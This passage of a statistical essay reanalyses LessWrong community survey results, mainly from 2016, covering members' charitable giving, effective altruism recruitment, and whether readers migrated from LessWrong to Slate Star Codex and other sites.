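The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, received more than MIRI and CFAR combined. The foundation, GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and the two charities that treat parasitic worms received about $715,000 in total. These figures cover all respondents, not only effective altruists. MIRI and CFAR's share of all reported giving fell from about a quarter in 2013 and 2014 to 11% in 2016.

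A few people could have caused that drop. The published standard deviation for CFAR is so large that at least one person must have reported giving it more than $54,000, which is over 40% of its total. The same calculation for MIRI gives a donation of at least $21,000, or 15% of its total. The malaria figure is more reliable, since its largest donation could have been as little as 6% of the total. Respondents reported all of the amounts themselves, and nobody checked them. Pressman had included "bug rights" charities as a joke to catch trolls, and four people reported giving them $1,083.

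### Did moral anxiety make people give more?

Effective altruists were arguing at the time about whether their appeals made people feel guilty, and whether guilt worked. Pressman asked respondents whether they had ever felt moral anxiety over effective altruism. About 30% said yes, and another 11% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Pressman left this second group out of the comparison of average donations:

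| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | $1,842 | $1,838 |
| Others | $258 | $480 |

Pressman thought it "fairly conclusive" that anxiety is not a good way to get people to give more. The table doesn't support using guilt, but it can't rule out an effect. Anxious people may have had less money, for example, and so would have given less even without the anxiety. The averages also seem to include many people who didn't enter a donation, since they cover 1,486 people, while Pressman's overall donation figures are based on only 820.

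Anxiety might instead turn people into effective altruists. Half of the anxious respondents called themselves effective altruists, compared with about 32% of those who were not anxious. Pressman's verdict was "Maybe". Effective altruism could just as easily make people anxious, since people who accept a demanding moral view have more reason to worry about falling short of it.

### Which communities had the most effective altruists?

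Pressman also counted how many of the people active in each online or local community were effective altruists. These groups overlap because many respondents belonged to several communities.

| | Effective altruists | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Hub | 87% | 99 |
| Rationalist Facebook | 59% | 151 |
| LessWrong meetups | 50% | 216 |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 50% | 352 |
| Slate Star Codex | 41% | 837 |
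| LessWrong | 38% | 354 |
| Hacker News | 36% | 253 |
| LessWrong chat channel | 25% | 77 |

People active on LessWrong were no more likely to be effective altruists than respondents in general. The share of effective altruists was higher at meetups and on social networks, where people tend to know each other personally. Friends may have recruited one another, or effective altruists may have been more eager to meet like-minded people. Even on the Effective Altruism Hub, a website for the movement, 13% of active users did not call themselves effective altruists.

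### How many effective altruists came from LessWrong?

Hurford and colleagues analysed a survey that opened in May 2014 and reached 813 people who said they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. The most common place they had first heard of the movement was LessWrong, named by 255 people (31%), followed by friends, named by 119. LessWrong was also the group they most often named as having drawn them further in.

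The sample may be unrepresentative, since many of these people found the survey through LessWrong, where the organisers had advertised it. Of the 813, 288 arrived through the LessWrong link. The organisers had failed to get GiveWell, which recommends charities, or the Centre for Effective Altruism to distribute the survey. One critic compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians through whichever churches agreed to announce the survey, and then finding that most of them were Catholic. The critic would not have been surprised if LessWrong readers were overrepresented by 5 or 10%, or by a factor of three.

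Hurford and colleagues pointed to a survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in which LessWrong came second among the ways people had found effective altruism. This makes it unlikely that LessWrong's high rank was due only to the advertising, but it doesn't show that the 31% figure is accurate.

They also compared the effective altruists who had come from LessWrong with those in the 2013 LessWrong survey. Among non-students, the median donation was $1,000 in the first group and $50 in the second, though the two groups should have been similar. The $50 looks too low, since Branwen found a median of $100 even with students included. Still, people in the first group were two years older on average and less likely to be students, so the two surveys probably attracted different people from the same forum.

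The next survey, in November 2015, reached 2,352 effective altruists. Its organisers at .impact released it first in the movement's main Facebook group so that they could compare later respondents with a known group. 20% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, and another 20% didn't answer the question. Among those who answered, LessWrong's share fell from 34% in 2014 to 25% in 2015, though the number of people rose from 255 to about 470. The share may have fallen because the movement was growing faster elsewhere, or only because the 2015 survey reached more people outside LessWrong. According to *EA survey 2017 series how do people get into EA*, LessWrong and personal contact were still the two most common introductions two years later.

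The raw counts are more reliable than the percentages, because people missing from the survey can only make the counts too low. In early 2014, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. The 468 effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey would have been roughly a quarter to a half of them. Todd may have used a stricter definition, but LessWrong readers were clearly a large part of the early movement.

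## Did the 2016 survey show that the community had scattered?

In the 2016 survey, only 13.4% of respondents said they regularly read LessWrong, while 63.7% regularly read Slate Star Codex, Alexander's blog. But we can't tell from the survey how many of the blog's readers had moved there from LessWrong, because it also reached many people who had never been active on the forum.

### Signs before 2016

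In 2012 Alexander wrote that the community was perhaps "no longer limited to people who check Less Wrong very often". He also asked respondents to describe the site in 140 characters. One wrote that it was dying, and another called it one of the few sane places on Earth.

The 2013 survey had 37% more respondents than the one before, but the number who had ever written for Main rose only from 102 to 103. The average time people spent on the site fell from 19 minutes a day to 13, though the median stayed at 10.

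### How quiet was LessWrong in 2016?

Of the people who said how often they commented, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong in the past year. Pressman called this "a pretty damning portrait" of the site's vitality. The figure is a little unfair as a measure of decline, since about two-thirds of respondents had never posted anything. The 668 people who had posted or commented at least once are a better group for measuring it. About 312 of them, or 47%, had commented in the past year, and only 87 did so more than once a month.

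Comparing the number of people in each group with 2014 is also useful:

| | 2014 (approximate) | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered an account | 530 | 1,120 |
| Registered but never posted | 220 | 270 |
| Only commented | 420 | 417 |
| Posted in Discussion but not Main | 210 | 179 |
| Posted in Main | 100 | 72 |

The 2016 survey had twice as many respondents as the 2014 survey, but fewer who had ever posted or commented. Most of the growth was in lurkers without an account, who went from 35% of respondents to 54%. Discussion was a less formal section of the site than Main. The 2014 numbers are calculated from the percentage changes that Pressman published.

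In-person contact held up better. In 2016, 157 respondents went to meetups regularly, about as many as in 2014. The number who said they saw other members "all the time" in everyday life, for example because they lived together, rose from about 110 to 158. 129 respondents had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through LessWrong.

### Where were people active instead?

Pressman listed about twenty communities and asked respondents which ones they were active in. People could tick several, and the 1,950 who answered ticked an average of 1.9 each. These were the most popular:

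| | Active members | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| Reddit's r/rational | 274 | 14% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 13% |
| Reddit's r/SlateStarCodex | 244 | 13% |
| Reddit's r/HPMOR | 230 | 12% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
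| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |

Pressman's published percentages are lower, at 11.5% for LessWrong and 27.1% for Slate Star Codex, because they include the more than 1,000 people who didn't answer the question. The communities rank in the same order either way, and Slate Star Codex had more active members than LessWrong and Tumblr combined.

Not all of these places were offshoots of LessWrong. Hacker News, a large forum for programmers, had been sending readers to LessWrong for years. The subreddit r/HPMOR was for fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and Pressman was impressed that it was still active a year after the story ended.

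The answers about reading habits were similar. Besides Slate Star Codex, three places had more regular readers than LessWrong: Ozy's blog Thing of Things (21.2%), Yudkowsky's Facebook page (18.6%) and the blog The Unit of Caring (16.5%). But another 36.1% of respondents read LessWrong "sometimes", so half still read it at least occasionally.

Pressman suspected that Tumblr would have a large lead over LessWrong by 2017 if the trend continued, but figures from only one year can't establish a trend.

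The comment sections show the contrast in activity more directly. Slate Star Codex had regular open threads, where readers could discuss anything. *OT49*, which Alexander posted after the survey had closed, drew 1,144 comments. In the post, he mainly worried about how to take pressure off these threads, and one idea was to have a bot start a new one after every 1,000 comments.

### Had these people moved from LessWrong?

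When the results came out, Pressman wrote only that the doubled turnout "seems consistent with" the idea that people had migrated and the community had not shrunk. In the later analysis, Pressman went further and concluded from the turnout that the community was alive and well but no longer on LessWrong.

Part of the doubling comes from counting the many people who seem to have opened the 2016 survey and given up early. About 22% of the 3,083 respondents left the question about their sex blank, compared with 1.3% in 2013. If we count only the roughly 2,420 people who answered basic questions of this kind, turnout rose by about 60% over 2014.

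Wider recruitment could explain that rise even if nobody had moved, since it probably brought in some people who had never been LessWrong regulars. About 10.3% of respondents had never heard of the Sequences, up from 7% in 2014. Another 11.7% (241 people) had found LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, so they had moved in the opposite direction, from the blog to the forum. Only 20 people named the blog as their route in 2013, but they had to write it in, whereas the 2016 survey listed it as an answer.

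It isn't clear whether Alexander also advertised the survey on Slate Star Codex. If he did, the share of respondents who read the blog (63.7%) partly reflects where people saw the link. Readers sharing the survey among themselves would have a similar but smaller effect. The figure can't be due only to advertising on the blog, however, since 181 respondents (10.1%) had never heard of the blog.

By most measures, the number of LessWrong veterans in the survey fell in 2016, when it should have risen if the survey had found many of them living elsewhere. The number who had ever posted fell from about 730 to 668, and the number who had been around since the Overcoming Bias days fell from about 210 to 171. Only the number who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose, from about 425 to 487. A third of the 2016 respondents skipped these questions, so the survey may have reached more veterans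 than it counted. Still, the extra turnout seems to have come mainly from people who had never posted on LessWrong.

Still, some of the best-known writers had certainly moved. Alexander was putting his essays on his own blog, and Pressman noted that Yudkowsky "currently resides" on Facebook. Some of their readers had very likely followed them. About 350 people who had once posted on LessWrong but had not commented for a year still filled in the long questionnaire. The newcomers also had some familiarity with LessWrong, since only 84 of the nearly 1,800 people who answered the question about reading it said they never read it or hadn't heard of it.

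The surveys could not track people from one site to another, because they were anonymous and each covered only those who answered that year. Suppose that 300 people left LessWrong and the community altogether, while 300 strangers discovered Slate Star Codex through a link. The totals would be the same as if 300 people had moved from the forum to the blog. Telling these cases apart would require surveying the same people repeatedly, or at least asking them where they used to spend their time and when they stopped. The 2016 data would allow a partial test, by checking where those 350 or so silent posters were now active, but this would leave out the lurkers who had moved and the people who had left for good.

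### Who had "never left"?

Pressman also asked whether people would consider rejoining LessWrong. Of the 1,646 who answered, 668 (40.6%) chose "I never left". This puzzled one reader, because only about 350 people had said they were active on the site.

Pressman guessed that people had understood the question to mean the community and not the website, and checked whether meetups could account for those who weren't active on the site. In the unfiltered data, 354 people were active on the site and 216 at meetups. Subtracting the 77 who were in both groups leaves 493. That is 175 fewer than the 668 who said they had never left, so about a quarter of the 668 were active neither on the site nor at meetups. The true number is probably higher, because Pressman's calculation assumes that all 493 said they had never left.

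The simplest explanation is that many of them were still reading. 881 people read LessWrong regularly or sometimes, more than enough to account for the gap, and a lurker who reads the site once a month hasn't really left it. Respondents also seem to have used "active" loosely, since more people called themselves active on LessWrong (353) than said they read it regularly (239).

We also can't treat the other 978 people as having left. The question had no option for people who had never joined, so someone who knew LessWrong only through Slate Star Codex had to say whether they would "rejoin" a site they had never used.

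### What did people dislike about LessWrong?

Pressman asked respondents to describe in their own words what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak and what was wrong with it now, then sorted the answers about its peak into categories. The most common complaints about its philosophy were narrow scholarship (20 people), arrogance (16), too much theory (14) and a lack of rigour (14). Ten people complained that LessWrong kept reinventing scholars' ideas, and ten that it was a personality cult. Thirteen said nothing had been wrong. The most common complaints about the community were that it was unwelcoming (12), had too much theory (12) and was prone to groupthink (11).

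These are very small numbers for a survey of 3,083 people, and Pressman warned readers not to rely on them. One person had sorted all the answers, and admitted to laziness and political bias. A reader noticed that Pressman had labelled one complaint about the attention given to Roko's Basilisk as a complaint that it got too little. Pressman had also forgotten to ask what was good about LessWrong, so the answers were bound to sound negative.

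Pressman didn't count the 2016 complaints about LessWrong but thought they were much the same as before, except that many more people said "It's dead." There also seemed to be more complaints about effective altruism and about the left having taken over the site.

Another reader looked for a typical complainer but found none. People who objected to one thing were not much more likely to object to another, and complainers varied widely in how much of LessWrong they had read. People who had both read and commented on the site made more complaints on average. They were especially likely to mention jargon, overly high standards and the site's design, but less likely to complain about the focus on AI. The reader ran no statistical tests, so these are only impressions, but they suggest that no single reform would have satisfied everyone.

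### What did they want from a successor?

| | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas with data | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Attention to outside sources | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Action in the real world | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Self-improvement | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Intensity | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| AI | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Pressman concluded that people wanted a more practical and empirical site with less about AI. Pressman was right about the practical and empirical part, although it is easy to say you want more evidence, and almost nobody will ask for less. Pressman also pointed out that rigour takes a lot of work and isn't much fun, and that it is hard to get people to do things they don't enjoy without paying them.

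The conclusion about AI is too strong. More people wanted less discussion of AI than wanted more, but 69% wanted the same amount or more. If the reader's impression about complaints is right, the people who wanted less may also have used LessWrong least. A new site that dropped AI to please them could have driven away LessWrong's most committed members.

Many people said they were willing to come back. Of those who answered, 33.8% would consider rejoining, another 12.5% would do so on certain conditions, and 13.1% would not. Leaving out those who had never left, 78% were at least open to it, though saying yes on a survey takes much less effort than writing an essay for the site. When Pressman asked about the conditions, people overwhelmingly wanted better content. This was hard to provide, because the site needed good writers to attract readers, and good writers had little reason to post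 where few people would read them.

### What happened next?

Pressman argued that past a certain point, reviving a dying site means founding it again, so anyone who wanted to revive LessWrong should ask themselves, "Could I have founded this site?" Pressman thought Alexander was best able to bring everyone back together, by inviting guest posts on Slate Star Codex and letting a team run an expanded version of it.

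Members argued about the options in June 2016. One suggested posting a weekly roundup on LessWrong of the best writing from elsewhere, so that people could stay where they were and still find each other's work. Someone replied that a subreddit called r/RationalistDiaspora already existed for this and was "basically dead", but offered to try a weekly thread anyway. Another proposal was to build Alexander a forum to his specification, but his readers might not have wanted one. In *OT49*, he had said he was moving away from the idea of a forum because it "wasn't too popular".

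In the end LessWrong did get a relaunch, in 2017, but it is unclear whether the survey results influenced the new site.

The 2017 LessWrong survey drew about 300 responses, the fewest since 2009. That January, Alexander had surveyed readers of his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and received 5,500 responses, according to *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017). This is good evidence that the blog had the larger audience by then, though it doesn't show where that audience came from.

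Turnout fell again, to 61 respondents in 2020, 98% below the 2016 figure. LessWrong is unlikely to have lost 98% of its readers in four years, so turnout must depend heavily on who runs the survey and how widely they advertise it. The 2016 rise also depended on these factors, so it is weak evidence that the community had migrated.
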